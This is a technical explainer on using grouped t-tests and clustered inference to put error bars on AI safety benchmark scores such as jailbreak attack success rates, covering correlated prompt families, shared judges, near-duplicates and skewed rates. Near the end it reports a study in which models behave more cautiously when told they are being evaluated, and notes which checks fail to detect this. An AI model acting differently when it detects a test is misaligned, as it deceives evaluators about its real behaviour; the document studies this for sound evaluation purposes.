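Student's t distributions with any degrees of freedom have this form, as do the logistic, the double exponential and every symmetric stable distribution (stable distributions arise as limits of sums of heavy-tailed variables). The most extreme familiar example is the Cauchy distribution, which results when V_j is one divided by the absolute value of another standard normal variable. Its tails are so heavy that it has no mean, so the test then concerns the median.

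This argument does not require the multipliers to be independent of each other. Ibragimov and Müller use this to justify the t-test on yearly regression coefficients in finance. Turbulent years tend to follow turbulent years, so the variances of neighbouring years are related, but a positive error in one year does not make a positive error more likely in the next. An equivalent case in AI evaluation would be a sampling setting that makes a model's responses more erratic on every family without making them more harmful on average. A setting that raised every family's attack success rate would not be equivalent, because it would push all the errors in the same direction.

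### Symmetry is necessary but not sufficient

A scale mixture of normals is always symmetric about μ, because Z_j is as likely to be positive as negative whatever the value of V_j. Measured attack success rates tend not to be symmetric. Below one half, higher rates have noisier estimates, so the multiplier depends on which side of the mean the family lies. If attacks mostly fail, the underlying rates will probably be skewed too, with many close to zero and a few much higher.

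Symmetry alone does not guarantee validity, however. Suppose that four of eight groups have no error, and that each of the other four is off by exactly c, with the sign decided by a fair coin. All four signs agree with probability 1/8. When they do, W equals 4, above the threshold of 3.55, so the 5% test rejects the true mean 12.5% of the time. If the four errors were normal, the test would reject it only 1.6% of the time, as shown in the table above. Normal errors vary in magnitude as well as sign, so even when all four have the same sign, they are seldom similar enough to produce a large t.

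In *Student's t-test for scale mixture errors*, Székely (2006) calculated how much larger the cut-offs must be to cover every symmetric distribution. He treats a symmetric error as a random magnitude whose sign is set by a coin flip, and looks for the magnitudes that require the largest cut-off. For a two-sided 5% test with very many groups, his computations give a cut-off of 2.24 instead of 1.96. He conjectures that the exact value is √5, which the computations support to three decimals. The ordinary cut-off is enough for scale mixtures of normals because their tails are at least as heavy as the normal's, relative to their variance. Székely notes that the approach doesn't apply to errors with lighter tails.

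No attack success rate strictly meets this assumption, because a rate between 0 and 1 cannot have the unlimited tails of a normal variable. In practice, the test can still be used if the normal approximation is good enough.

### From normal variables to averages of many prompts

Ibragimov and Müller carry the theorem over to real data with a large-sample argument. The number of groups q stays fixed while the total number of items n grows. The argument requires that, as n grows, the scaled errors

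√n(X₁ − μ), …, √n(X_q − μ)

converge jointly to independent normal variables with mean zero and variances σ₁², …, σ_q², not all of which are zero. Multiplying every error by √n leaves t unchanged, since the factor cancels between numerator and denominator. The distribution of t therefore approaches the one it would have if the group estimates were exactly normal, and the theorem applies to that distribution.

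The same cancellation works for any other rate of convergence, and the analyst does not need to know the rate. The limits can also be scale mixtures of normals, so the result covers averages of data with infinite variance, provided their limit is symmetric.

The analyst never needs an accurate estimate of the variance. With eight equally noisy groups, the standard deviation of s² is √(2/7), or 53%, of its mean, and adding prompts does not reduce that percentage. The higher cut-off, 2.36 instead of 1.96, compensates for this uncertainty. Clustered standard errors need a growing number of clusters to average out the error in the variance estimate. Ibragimov and Müller's 2008 slides describe this as requiring "an infinite amount of independence". Their own method requires only that q estimates be independent.

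Each group does need many items that are at most weakly related, so that the central limit theorem can make its average approximately normal. Even a very large prompt family may not meet this condition. *Cluster-Robust Inference* points out that the required convergence fails in the simplest model of related data, in which every item in a cluster shares a random effect. For a family of m items, the variance of √m times the mean score is σ² times the design effect. With ρ = 0.1, the design effect rises from 3.4 for 25 items to about 251 for 2,500, and it grows without limit as m increases.

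This is a serious objection to justifying the test by the number of prompts alone, but the test can still be valid for related prompts. Ibragimov and Müller discuss two versions of a household survey that covers 12 villages. In the first, each village consists of 30 to 80 neighbourhoods, and only households in the same neighbourhood resemble each other. A village average then combines many nearly independent neighbourhoods, so the central limit theorem applies. The same would be true of a group made up of dozens of prompt families. In the second version, all the households in a village are alike, as the prompts built from a single jailbreak template may be. Averaging then doesn't make the village estimates any closer to normal. The test is still valid if the differences between villages follow a normal distribution or a scale mixture of normals, because the theorem behind the test applies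 to them directly.

### In what sense the test is efficient

A test can stay within its level by hardly ever rejecting the null hypothesis, so its power also matters. Ibragimov and Müller prove that, when the group variances are equal, the grouped t-test is at least as powerful as any other scale-invariant test that stays within the 5% level for every set of variances. A test is scale-invariant if multiplying all the errors by the same number does not change its result.

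Any competing test must stay within the 5% level for every set of variances, including equal ones. When the variances are equal, the ordinary t-test is known to be the most powerful scale-invariant test, so a competitor could beat it there only by exceeding that level. The t-test meets the same requirement as its competitors because, by the theorem, it also stays within the level for all other variances.

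In large samples too, any test with more power than the grouped t-test in some equal-variance setting will reject a true value too often under some other data-generating process that satisfies the convergence condition. This rules out using the data to choose the number of groups, because a procedure that switched to more groups whenever the data looked independent enough would gain power in some cases but reject true values too often in others.

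The result is of little use when the variances are known to be very different. Suppose that seven groups have a variance of 1 and the eighth has a variance of 100. The unweighted mean of the groups has a variance of 107/64, or 1.67. Weighting each group by the inverse of its true variance would reduce this to 0.14. The grouped t-test remains valid here, but an analyst with reliable outside knowledge of the variances could get a much more precise estimate. Equal variances are a reasonable benchmark for a safety evaluation whose groups have similar sizes and compositions.

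### When the families have different true rates

The theorem allows the groups to have different variances but assumes they share the same mean. Prompt families often violate this assumption because their true success rates clearly differ. How this affects the test depends on the quantity being tested.

Take the fixed-benchmark target first. Let group j have its own fixed success rate μ_j, let μ̄ be the average of these rates, and suppose that every group estimate has the same variance σ². The mean X̄ is still centred on μ̄, with variance σ²/q, so the differences between groups do not affect it at all. They do affect s, because

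E(s²) = σ² + Σ(μ_j − μ̄)²/(q − 1).

The t-test counts the second term as sampling error, although it isn't sampling error for this target. When the variances are equal, X̄ and s are independent, and fixed differences between the μ_j make large values of s more likely. This makes large values of t less likely, so the test is conservative.

The loss can be severe, as in the benchmark with ten attack types and 25 prompts each, where five attacks succeed 10% of the time and five succeed 30% of the time. The within-attack variance averages 0.15, so σ² = 0.15/25 = 0.006. The differences between the attacks add 0.1/9, or 0.011, to the expected value of s². The standard error is then about 4.1 percentage points, although the correct figure for these ten attacks is 2.4. If all ten estimates were normal with variance 0.006, a nominal 5% test would reject the true average only about 0.2% of the time.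 A narrower interval based on the variation within each attack is a much better choice for estimating the average over these ten attacks.

The real variances in this example are unequal, since outcomes with a 30% rate vary more than outcomes with a 10% rate. The formula for E(s²) still holds if σ² stands for the average variance, so the squared standard error remains too large on average. But X̄ and s are no longer independent, and the argument that the test must be conservative no longer applies exactly.

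For the wider-population target, the differences between families are real sampling error. If each group is one family, its estimate is

X_j = μ + a_j + e_j,

where a_j is the family's departure from the population average and e_j is the noise from its particular prompts and responses. All the estimates now have the same mean μ, but a_j becomes part of the error, so its distribution matters. Ibragimov and Müller show that if a_j follows a scale mixture of normals and e_j is normal with a variance that doesn't depend on a_j, then their sum is also a scale mixture of normals, and the test is valid.

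The test's size can differ from its nominal level when the family effects are not normal, even if they are symmetric. Suppose that half of all attacks succeed 10% of the time and half succeed 30% of the time, and that the evaluator draws attacks at random, one per group, with enough prompts to make e_j very small. This population is symmetric around 20%, but its tails are much lighter than a normal distribution's. With four groups, a 5% test of the true average has a size of 12.5%, by direct counting, because that is how often all four attacks are of the same kind, which leaves almost no variation between the groups. The size is 7.0% with eight groups, 3.9% with twelve and 7.7% with sixteen. More prompts per attack would not help, because e_j is already very small.

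Comparing two models on the same families makes symmetry easier to defend. If each model is equally likely to be the weaker one on any given attack, and by the same margins, swapping their names doesn't change the distribution of the differences, so the distribution is symmetric around zero. The differences could still have light tails.

Many benchmarks mix the two situations. An evaluator might take four templates from a public list of jailbreaks and four from an internal red team, whose attacks succeed more often. The templates within each source are random draws, but the gap in success rates between the sources is fixed by the design. If the target average weights both sources equally, the gap adds no error to X̄ but still inflates s, which makes the test more conservative. If the wider population contains the two kinds of attack in other proportions, X̄ estimates the wrong average, and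 the theorem does not cover that error.

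## Are scores from different prompt families independent?

Often they are not, and the theorem behind the grouped t-test doesn't cover that case.

The grouped t-test requires each group's error to be independent of the other groups' errors. A group's error is the difference between its estimate and the true average μ. This error would vary if an evaluator repeated the whole study on the same model with new prompt families, responses and verdicts.

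Testing a single model on every prompt doesn't by itself make the groups dependent. Across many models, success rates for role-play attacks and for encoded requests are probably strongly correlated, since a badly trained model will be weak against both. But the evaluation concerns one model, which stays the same in every repetition, so its general weakness is part of μ rather than error. Similarly, two thermometers can agree closely across a hundred patients and still have unrelated errors on each one.

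A model's general weakness becomes a source of error when the claim is about more than one model. Suppose a laboratory trains one model with a new safety method and reports that the method lowers attack success rates. Another training run might have produced a model that was a few points better or worse against every prompt family. Because this difference affects all the families, the laboratory has only one observation of the method, even if it tests eight families.

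A system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before the user's messages, raises the same issue. The system prompt is a fixed condition if the claim is about the model under those exact instructions. But if the claim is about the model as many different customers will deploy it, the effect of the one system prompt tested is an error shared by every group.

### How correlation between groups inflates t

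Suppose that all q group estimates have variance σ² and that any two of them have correlation r (a different quantity from ρ, the correlation between items of the same family). Their sum then has variance qσ² + q(q − 1)rσ², so the variance of the mean is

(σ²/q) × [1 + (q − 1)r].

The t-test estimates this variance by s²/q. But the groups differ from each other less when their errors move together, and the expected value of s² is only σ²(1 − r). If the estimates are jointly normal, t is therefore exactly

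√[(1 + (q − 1)r)/(1 − r)]

times a variable with the usual Student's t distribution. The size of a nominal 5% test follows directly.

| Correlation r between groups | 4 groups | 8 groups | 16 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 0.02 | 5.5% | 6.4% | 8.4% |
| 0.05 | 6.3% | 8.8% | 13.7% |
| 0.1 | 7.7% | 12.9% | 22.0% |
| 0.2 | 11.0% | 21.4% | 35.6% |

With ten groups and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the test's false positive rate is about 15%. Adding groups makes the problem worse, because the test's standard error keeps shrinking while the error shared by the groups does not.

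The simplest source of such a correlation is one error c that affects all the groups equally:

X_j = μ + c + e_j.

The mean X̄ also contains c, so c cancels out of every deviation X_j − X̄ and does not affect s. The test therefore cannot detect a judge's uniform bias, and neither can any other statistic computed from the differences between groups.

Even a fairly small common error can make the calculated standard error too small. If the standard deviation of c is one third of that of the separate errors e_j, then r = 0.1. In the earlier example with eight attack families, Model A's rates had a standard deviation of 10.25 points, so a common error with a standard deviation of about 3.4 points would give r = 0.1. The correct standard error would then be 5.0 points instead of 3.6. The paired differences between the two models had a standard deviation of only 3.58 points, so a common error of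 1.2 points would give the same r. Pairing removes many common errors, but it also makes the comparison more sensitive to any that remain.

Correlations between groups are rarely all equal. If the variances are equal, the formula is still a good approximation when it uses the average correlation over all pairs of groups. For instance, if two of eight groups are near-copies with a correlation of 0.9 and the rest are independent, the average is 0.9/28, or about 0.03, and the test's size is roughly 7%.

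Unequal variances partly offset the excess rejections caused by positive correlation, because they make the test conservative. Ibragimov and Müller calculated that with four groups, some with five times the standard deviation of the others, r has to exceed 0.4 before the size rises above 5%. They also considered correlations that fade with the distance between groups, as they might between successive years. With four equally noisy groups, the correlation between neighbours has to exceed 0.18 before the size passes 7.5%. Negative correlations make the test reject too rarely.

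### When one judge scores every family

Most safety evaluations use the same judge for every prompt. If an evaluator makes a claim about how many responses are actually harmful, the judge's strictness is an error shared by all the groups. It is not an error if the evaluator reports only the share of responses that one named judge marks as harmful, because the judge's strictness is then part of the score's definition.

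Messing treats judge models as fixed in his statistical model, because evaluators usually choose them deliberately and don't want to generalise to a population of judges. But his intervals also allow for new judges and temperatures. He notes that this makes them too wide when the target is a fixed panel, where their coverage is 99% to 100%.

If the common error accounts for a share w of the score's variance, it inflates t in a grouped t-test by a factor of 1/√(1 − w). Messing found a share of 43.8% for judges' strictness on AILuminate. At that share, t would be 1.33 times too large, and a 5% test with eight families would reject a true value about 12% of the time. *CyclicJudge* (2026) reports that differences between judges' average scores accounted for more than 94% of the variance on MT-Bench, a test of general chat ability, at the benchmark's default settings. With w = 0.94, the standard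 error would be about a quarter of the correct value.

Adding prompts doesn't make ordinary 95% intervals more reliable. Messing tested these intervals on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of model responses, and found that their coverage fell as the number of items increased. He projects that using three judges and three versions of the judging prompt on AILuminate would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost.

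Comparing two models removes a judge's general strictness if it affects both equally. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), a paper on safety scoring without correct labels, states that disagreements between judges over calibration add to the variance of absolute scores but cancel when one model's score is subtracted from another's.

Judge errors don't cancel if the judge treats the models differently. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) illustrates this problem for attack success rates. Suppose two models are equally safe, but one writes long refusals that mention the dangerous topic. A judge might wrongly flag 5% of that model's harmless responses and only 2% of the other's. If nearly all responses are harmless, this creates a false gap of about three points in every family. With a standard error of 1.27 points, as in the earlier comparison, a test at the 5% level would find a significant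 difference about half the time.

One way to make judge error visible is to randomly assign a different judge to each group. Differences in strictness then add to the spread between groups, so the t-test accounts for them. The error bar becomes wider, but it applies to a claim that doesn't depend on one judge. The method needs as many judges as groups, because two groups with the same judge would share that judge's error.

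### Shared requests and near-duplicates

The jailbreak benchmark by Maple and colleagues applies its attacks to one list of seed prompts, and an analyst can group the success rates by attack, hazard or seed. If the analyst groups them by attack, all the groups share the error introduced by the choice of seeds.

The size of the problem depends mainly on the number of seeds. Suppose that 20% of attacked prompts draw a harmful response on average, so the total variance of a score is 0.16. Suppose also that differences between attacks account for 10% of this variance, differences between seeds for 20%, and everything else for 70%. With 264 seeds, the average seed effect has a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, compared with 12.6 points for the differences between attacks. The correlation r between groups is then less than 0.01, which is harmless. With ten seeds, r would be about 0.1,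 and with ten attacks a test at the 5% level would reject a true null hypothesis about 16% of the time.

Grouping the same benchmark by hazard would be far riskier for a claim about attacks in general. Each of the eleven hazards has its own 24 seeds, so no seed appears in two groups, but every group uses the same eleven attacks. If those attacks happen to be stronger than attacks in general, all eleven group scores will be too high. With the same invented variances, and no further differences between hazards, r is 0.45, and a nominal 5% test rejects the true average about half the time. A claim about these eleven attacks only does not have this problem, because their average strength is not an error in that case.

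Flawed seeds can have a similar effect. *Comparison requires valid measurement* points out that many supposedly harmful prompts in jailbreak studies are not really harmful, and that models often comply with them without any attack. If two of ten seeds are flawed in this way and the judge counts compliance as success, they may add up to 20 percentage points to the success rate of every attack.

Near-duplicates can also link groups without appearing in any list of seeds. Maple and colleagues note that many jailbreaks are parameterized families, in which one technique has many configurations. Two configurations could easily have different names and end up in different groups. A shared writer can also link groups, because a red-team member who writes prompts for several attack families brings the same habits and skill to all of them.

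*RAW* (2026), a study of refusals in logs of real conversations, shows how much the choice of how to group conversations can matter. It treats messages as near-duplicates if their embeddings (numerical representations of their meaning) have a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. Where the logs identify users, it also groups conversations by user. In one of the 13 datasets, grouping by user made the standard error 6.55 times as large as it was when conversations were treated as independent, a design effect of about 43. Across all 13, the number of statistically significant effects fell from ten to seven.

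Prompt families may also lack sharp boundaries. A persona attack resembles a role-play attack, which resembles a request for fiction. Ibragimov and Müller simulated a similar situation with 128 observations on a grid of 8 rows and 16 columns, where the correlation between two observations fell exponentially with distance. They split the grid into rectangular blocks and treated each block as a group, so observations on either side of a border were correlated across groups. The table shows the size of a nominal 5% test with normal errors.

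| Correlation between adjacent observations | 2 groups | 4 groups | 8 groups | 16 groups | All observations treated as independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.1% | 5.1% | 5.5% |
| 0.14 | 5.1% | 5.4% | 5.9% | 7.5% | 15.1% |
| 0.37 | 5.6% | 7.5% | 10.6% | 16.9% | 39.8% |

Larger blocks work better because a smaller share of their observations lies near a border, but they also mean fewer groups, which reduces the test's power. In the most strongly correlated case, after correcting for differences in the false rejection rate, the test rejected a false value 64% of the time with 16 groups and 41% with four. With skewed errors instead of normal ones, the false rejection rate in that case rose slightly, to 9.5% with four groups and 17.9% with 16.

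### Measured correlations within families

Correlation within a prompt family is harmless when the whole family is in one group. If an analyst unknowingly splits a family between two groups, however, it becomes correlation between the groups. When each group contains m items and all of them come from the same family, the correlation between the two group estimates is

r = mρ/(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Even a small ρ produces a large r if each group has enough items. With ρ = 0.1 and 100 items per group, r is 0.92.

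The most detailed measurements of ρ come from Qiu, whose GSM-Symbolic study appeared in November 2026. He used 250 problem templates with 20 variants each and generated 64 answers to every problem with a small mathematics model. To estimate the model's score over the whole pool, he repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems with the same mix of difficulty levels, changing only the number of templates.

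| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of ordinary 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 points | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 points | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 points | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 points | 51% |

Coverage is above 95% in the first row because drawing so many of the available templates without replacement makes the estimate vary less than the ordinary formula assumes. Qiu estimated ρ at about 0.74 within templates. By the formula above, two groups of ten variants from the same template would have a correlation of 0.97, so the second group would add almost no information.

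Qiu's first analysis contained this kind of hidden link. To estimate ρ on one part of the data and check the predictions on another, he divided the templates at random within each difficulty level. No template appeared in both parts, but GSM-Symbolic's three levels are easier and harder versions of the same 100 original questions. As a result, 28 to 37 of the roughly 35 questions in the first part also appeared in the second at another level.

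Qiu repeated the analysis with the parts divided by original question. For the average share of correct answers, the estimate of ρ barely changed, from 0.73 to 0.74. For the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, it fell from 0.42 to 0.28, and coverage of the adjusted intervals on the ten-template sets fell from 80% to 76%. Some of this change may have come from the first part having fewer distinct questions rather than from the leak. The same problem could go unnoticed in a safety benchmark that translates, paraphrases or disguises the same requests if an analyst groups prompts by type of disguise.

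Correlations were much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories. Qiu used published results from 129 AI systems and found that, for the median system, differences between repositories explained only 3.4% of the variance in success. When all 40 tasks in a sample came from one repository, the coverage of ordinary intervals still fell from 95% to 83%. Much of the repository effect reflected differences in difficulty, and removing those differences lowered the median share of variance to 1.2%.

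Items can have a high ρ without coming from a common source. Qiu divided MATH-500, another mathematics benchmark, into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty, and found a ρ of 0.40. The ordinary intervals were far too narrow when whole combinations were drawn at random, but their coverage rose to 99% when the mix of combinations was fixed. The grouping reduced coverage only because the mix changed from sample to sample. Similarly, if every version of a safety benchmark must contain the same proportions of hazards, differences between hazards do not add to the error of its overall score.

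All three are capability benchmarks, and Qiu warns that ρ depends on both the model and the benchmark. On SWE-bench, ρ ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across the middle 90% of systems. No published study appears to have measured ρ within families of attacks or paraphrases for a fixed model. Kaur assumes a value of 0.1 for safety prompts.

The rates Maple and colleagues report for different hazards limit how much the hazard can matter. If rates lie between a and b and average p, their variance cannot exceed (b − p)(p − a). Dividing by p(1 − p) gives the largest possible ρ. Whatever the average was, the range from 1.56% to 20.31% before any attack limits ρ to about 0.11, and the range from 14.78% to 22.66% under attack limits it to about 0.01. These rates combine many systems, so ρ could be higher for a single system, and they don't show how similar scores are for prompts that share an attack.

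*RefusalBench* (2026), which tests refusals of biological research prompts, attributes only 2.2% of the variance in outcomes to the identity of the prompt. That would suggest weak correlation even between repeated responses to one prompt, but the figure combines several models. Differences between models add to the total variance, so the share for one fixed model could be larger. The share also depends on the scale used to measure variance. The benchmark's variance between prompts is 0.405 in log-odds, and the usual conversion for logistic models, 0.405/(0.405 + π²/3), gives a share of 11%.

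Paired comparisons can have much lower correlations, but these still matter in large groups. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* reports a median ρ of 0.001 for score differences across the nine pairs of models on MMLU-Pro. Even the pair with a design effect of 31.5 had a ρ of only 0.036.

The same analysis tried other ways of dividing the questions. If the questions are independent, MMLU-Pro is too small to reliably detect four of the nine gaps between models. That number is six when the questions are grouped by subject, five when each subject is split in half, and nine when the questions are grouped by difficulty. Random groups give four again, as expected.

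Splitting subjects into halves can make results look too certain. For the pair of models with a ρ of 0.036, two halves of the same subject have a correlation of about 0.94 if subjects count as random draws. A grouped t-test on the 28 halves would then reject a true null hypothesis about 17% of the time, because it would treat halves of only 14 subjects as 28 independent groups.

### Overlap between safety benchmarks

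An evaluator might use whole benchmarks as groups, for example to test whether a model is safe on average across several of them. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied how much eight safety benchmarks overlap. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, models each response using the test-taker's ability, the item's difficulty, and how sharply the item separates strong test-takers from weak ones. The researchers collected responses from 192 language models and used the 134 with complete data to compare abilities across benchmarks.

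Three underlying factors explained 77% of the variance between models, compared with 47% for a single factor. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether models refuse harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Both had negative correlations (−0.67 to −0.77) with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless requests that look dangerous. The researchers call the factor behind these three scores refusal strictness. The second factor, truthfulness, was nearly unrelated to refusal strictness, but the third, contextual harm, had a correlation of 0.65 with it.

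These are correlations across models, so they don't directly measure r. For one fixed model, the errors on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench could be unrelated despite the correlation of 0.89, as with the two thermometers. If the claim is only about the average over these particular benchmarks, the overlap isn't a problem by itself.

Dependence between benchmarks does matter for a claim about safety in general, because the benchmarks are then treated as a sample from a wider population of possible tests. A model that refuses unusually readily will look safer on both HarmBench and SORRY-Bench than it would across that population, so the two are closer to repeated samples of one kind of behaviour than to independent draws. Grouping by factor would leave only three groups, for which the 5% cut-off for t is 4.30, and even those might be dependent because refusal strictness and contextual harm are correlated.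 The average would also be hard to interpret, since a model that refuses more can gain on some benchmarks and lose on OR-Bench-Hard.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also tested for a more troubling common error: a model that recognises an evaluation may behave more cautiously than in ordinary use. They simulated this with system prompts that told models they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. When the instruction applied to every item, measured ability rose by a median of 1.69 on the log-odds scale. For a typical item, that increase would reduce a 20% chance of a harmful response to about 4%.

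A check for unusual response patterns caught 90% or more of the runs in which models were cautious only on selected items, but only 35% of those in which they were cautious throughout. Comparing the result with the model's earlier ability estimate caught 84% of the runs in which models were cautious throughout. A grouped t-test has the same weakness as the pattern check because it relies on differences within a single set of results. Kaur makes the related argument that if a model switches to a single policy whenever it detects a test, all the results pass through that policy, so more tests cannot provide more information than the policy lets through.

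### What can a test for the right grouping detect?

Econometricians have developed several tests of whether a grouping captures the dependence in a dataset. The simplest comes from Ibragimov and Müller's original work. The analyst takes each group's deviation from a weighted average of the groups, divides it by the group's ordinary standard error, and adds up the squares. If the ordinary standard errors are correct and the groups are independent, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution with q − 1 degrees of freedom. For Model A's eight attack families, the sum is about 51, far above the 5% cut-off of 14.1, so the prompts clearly cannot be treated as independent draws with one common success rate. But the test relies on the eight families being independent, and an error common to all of them would leave the sum unchanged.

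Ibragimov and Müller's 2016 paper on inference with few heterogeneous clusters introduced a test of whether standard errors are correct when clustered by much smaller groups than the few large clusters. An evaluator with 40 jailbreak templates of eight broad types could use it to check whether the templates are independent or whether templates of the same type have related errors.

*Testing for the appropriate level of clustering in linear regression models* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2023) proposed two further tests, one for a single coefficient and one for several. Both compare a variance estimate based on the fine groups with one based on the coarse groups, as MacKinnon (2021) explains. For an average score, the fine estimate adds up the squared total deviation of each template, and the coarse estimate does the same for each type. The difference consists of products of deviations from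 different templates of the same type. These products should roughly cancel out if templates are independent, and should be mostly positive if templates of the same type tend to deviate in the same direction.

*Reclustering* (Fukumoto, 2025) offers a method that works in small samples. The analyst randomly rearranges the fine groups into new coarse groups many times and recalculates a statistic, such as the clustered standard error, each time. If the 40 templates are independent, grouping them by their real types should give a value typical of the random groupings. A standard error well above most of the random ones suggests that templates of the same type are not independent.

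The test in *A Modified Randomization Test for the Level of Clustering* (2021) works with a small, fixed number of groups, whereas Ibragimov and Müller's test requires many fine groups and MacKinnon's requires many coarse ones. But it is conservative, especially when the groups are similar. It also cannot detect negative correlation, though this matters less because ignoring negative correlation makes standard errors too large.

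These tests can find links only within the coarse groups that the analyst proposes, and they can't detect an error that is the same in every group. If all eight types use the same requests, for example, a test of templates against types won't reveal the overlap.

A test can also easily miss real dependence when there are few groups. Suppose eight templates come in four pairs, and the errors within each pair have a correlation of 0.3. A standard 5% F-test that compares the variation between pairs with the variation within them detects this correlation only 13% of the time. If the analyst then treats the eight templates as independent, the grouped t-test rejects a true null hypothesis between 8% and 9% of the time.

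MacKinnon describes a sequential procedure that moves from finer to coarser groups while limiting the overall chance of wrongly rejecting an adequate level of grouping. This does not limit the error rate of a later t-test on the chosen groups, because the procedure may stop while the groups are still too fine.

Ibragimov and Müller's efficiency result rules out using the data to choose the groups, so they conclude that an analyst needs some prior knowledge of the correlations. With 40 years of exchange rates, for example, it is debatable whether averages over eight-year blocks are roughly independent, and business cycles would rule out four-year blocks. For a safety benchmark, the comparable knowledge is a record of the seed request, template, author and judge behind each score.

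## What do rare failures, skewness and heavy tails do to the test?

Even with independent groups, the grouped t-test can give badly wrong results if the group estimates are far from normally distributed. For example, if an evaluator tests ten attack families but happens to miss the rare kind that makes the model fail, the confidence interval will contain only 0%, even if the model actually fails 4% of the time.

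Infinite variance, skewness and the concentration of failures in a few families affect the test in different ways. Heavy tails do little harm if they are symmetric. Skewness makes upper limits too low, and the interval can collapse when a few families account for most of the failures.

### Infinite variance

A score between 0 and 1 always has finite variance. If the families' success rates average p, their variance is at most p(1 − p), and it reaches that maximum only if every family's rate is either 0 or 1. With an average of 4%, the standard deviation between families is therefore at most 19.6 percentage points.

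Measures of severity, cost or loss have no such ceiling. For example, if an evaluator records how much money a purchasing agent loses, a single run could lose more than all the others combined. Economists often describe such data with a power law, P(X > x) ≈ Cx^(−ζ), where a smaller tail index ζ means a heavier tail. The variance is finite only if ζ is above 2, and the mean only if ζ is above 1. Ibragimov and colleagues give typical estimates of 1.5 to 3 for incomes and about 1.5 for wealth. When ζ is between 1 and 2, the average of n independent observations still converges to the mean, but its typical error shrinks only in proportion to n^(1/ζ − 1). With ζ = 1.2, ten times as much data makes the error 1.5 times smaller, compared with 3.2 times smaller when the variance is finite.

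Ibragimov and Müller tested their method on simulated time series driven by shocks from symmetric stable distributions with tail indices of 1.2 and 1.8, both of which have infinite variance. In the moving-average series, each value is a weighted sum of eleven consecutive shocks. In the autoregressive series, each value is half the previous one plus a new shock. They split each series into consecutive blocks, which they used as groups. The table shows how often a nominal 5% test rejected the true value.

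| Series | Tail index | Observations | 2 groups | 4 groups | 8 groups | 16 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving average | 1.2 | 100 | 3.8% | 3.4% | 4.7% | 9.8% |
| Moving average | 1.2 | 1,000 | 3.6% | 3.1% | 2.9% | 3.1% |
| Moving average | 1.8 | 100 | 4.9% | 5.0% | 6.7% | 12.1% |
| Moving average | 1.8 | 1,000 | 4.9% | 4.7% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Autoregressive | 1.2 | 100 | 3.9% | 3.2% | 3.7% | 5.4% |
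| Autoregressive | 1.2 | 1,000 | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Autoregressive | 1.8 | 100 | 4.7% | 4.4% | 5.3% | 6.9% |
| Autoregressive | 1.8 | 1,000 | 4.7% | 4.6% | 4.8% | 4.8% |

With 1,000 observations, the test's false rejection rate never exceeds 5%, and heavier tails make the test more conservative. It rejects too often only in the short series. When 100 observations are split into 16 groups, each group has six or seven. The moving average links values up to ten steps apart, so neighbouring groups contain many of the same shocks. Heavier-tailed shocks produce fewer false rejections than lighter-tailed ones in every short series, which suggests that the excess rejections come from dependence rather than infinite variance.

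These results depend on symmetry, but losses are usually one-sided. If a purchasing agent can make huge losses but not huge gains, the average of its heavy-tailed losses approaches a skewed stable distribution. That distribution is not a scale mixture of normals, so the theorem doesn't cover a confidence interval for the agent's average loss. A comparison of two agents is easier to justify, because the difference between their average losses is symmetric around zero if they are equally prone to large losses.

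### Skewness

When most attacks fail, attack success rates tend to be skewed to the right. This skewness links the error in the mean to the error in the standard deviation. For q independent estimates from one distribution,

Cov(X̄, s²) = κ/q, where κ = E[(X − μ)³].

Right skew means that κ is positive, so a sample with too low a mean also tends to have too small a standard deviation. Its confidence interval is then short and centered too low, so it can miss the true value. A sample that includes an extreme family has too high a mean, but its standard deviation is usually large enough that the interval still includes the true value.

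A standard large-sample formula (the first term of an Edgeworth expansion) gives the approximate size of this effect. If γ = κ/σ³ is the skewness and an upper limit is meant to be too low with probability α, the actual probability is about

α + γ(2z² + 1)φ(z)/(6√q),

where z is the normal cut-off and φ the standard normal density. For a one-sided 95% limit, the added term is 0.11γ/√q. The probability that a lower limit is too high falls by the same amount. A claim that an attack success rate is below some threshold relies on the upper limit, so right skew leads evaluators to approve unsafe models too often. If most attacks succeed, the rates are more likely to be skewed to the left, and the upper limit errs on the cautious side.

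The two changes cancel in the total error rate of a two-sided test, so skewness can look harmless. Ibragimov and Müller simulated 128 independent observations with errors from a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which has a skewness of 2.8. The size of a nominal 5% test rose only to 5.4% with four groups, 5.7% with eight and 6.3% with sixteen. By the formula above, however, with sixteen groups the upper limit would be too low about 4.6% of the time and the lower limit too high about 0.4% of the time, instead of 2.5% each.

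Averaging also helps the test in those simulations, because each of the sixteen groups contains eight independent observations, which reduces the skewness of a group estimate from 2.8 to 1.0. Prompts that share an attack don't provide this benefit. *A More Robust t-Test* (Müller, 2020) gives a sense of what happens without averaging by simulating the ordinary t-test on individual observations from skewed populations. The table shows how often a nominal 5% test rejected the true mean.

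| Population | 50 observations | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.0% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 4.7% | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| Log-normal | 10.0% | 8.2% | 5.9% |
| Pareto, tail index 2.5 | 13.6% | 11.5% | 7.9% |
| 95% narrow normal, 5% log-normal | 18.8% | 15.4% | 9.6% |

The log-normal distribution has lighter tails than Student's t with three degrees of freedom, but it causes about twice as many false rejections with 50 observations because it is skewed. The mixture in the last row most resembles a safety benchmark in which most attack families behave similarly and a few are very different. The test's error rate for this mixture is still nearly 10% with 500 observations, and most benchmarks have far fewer than 500 families.

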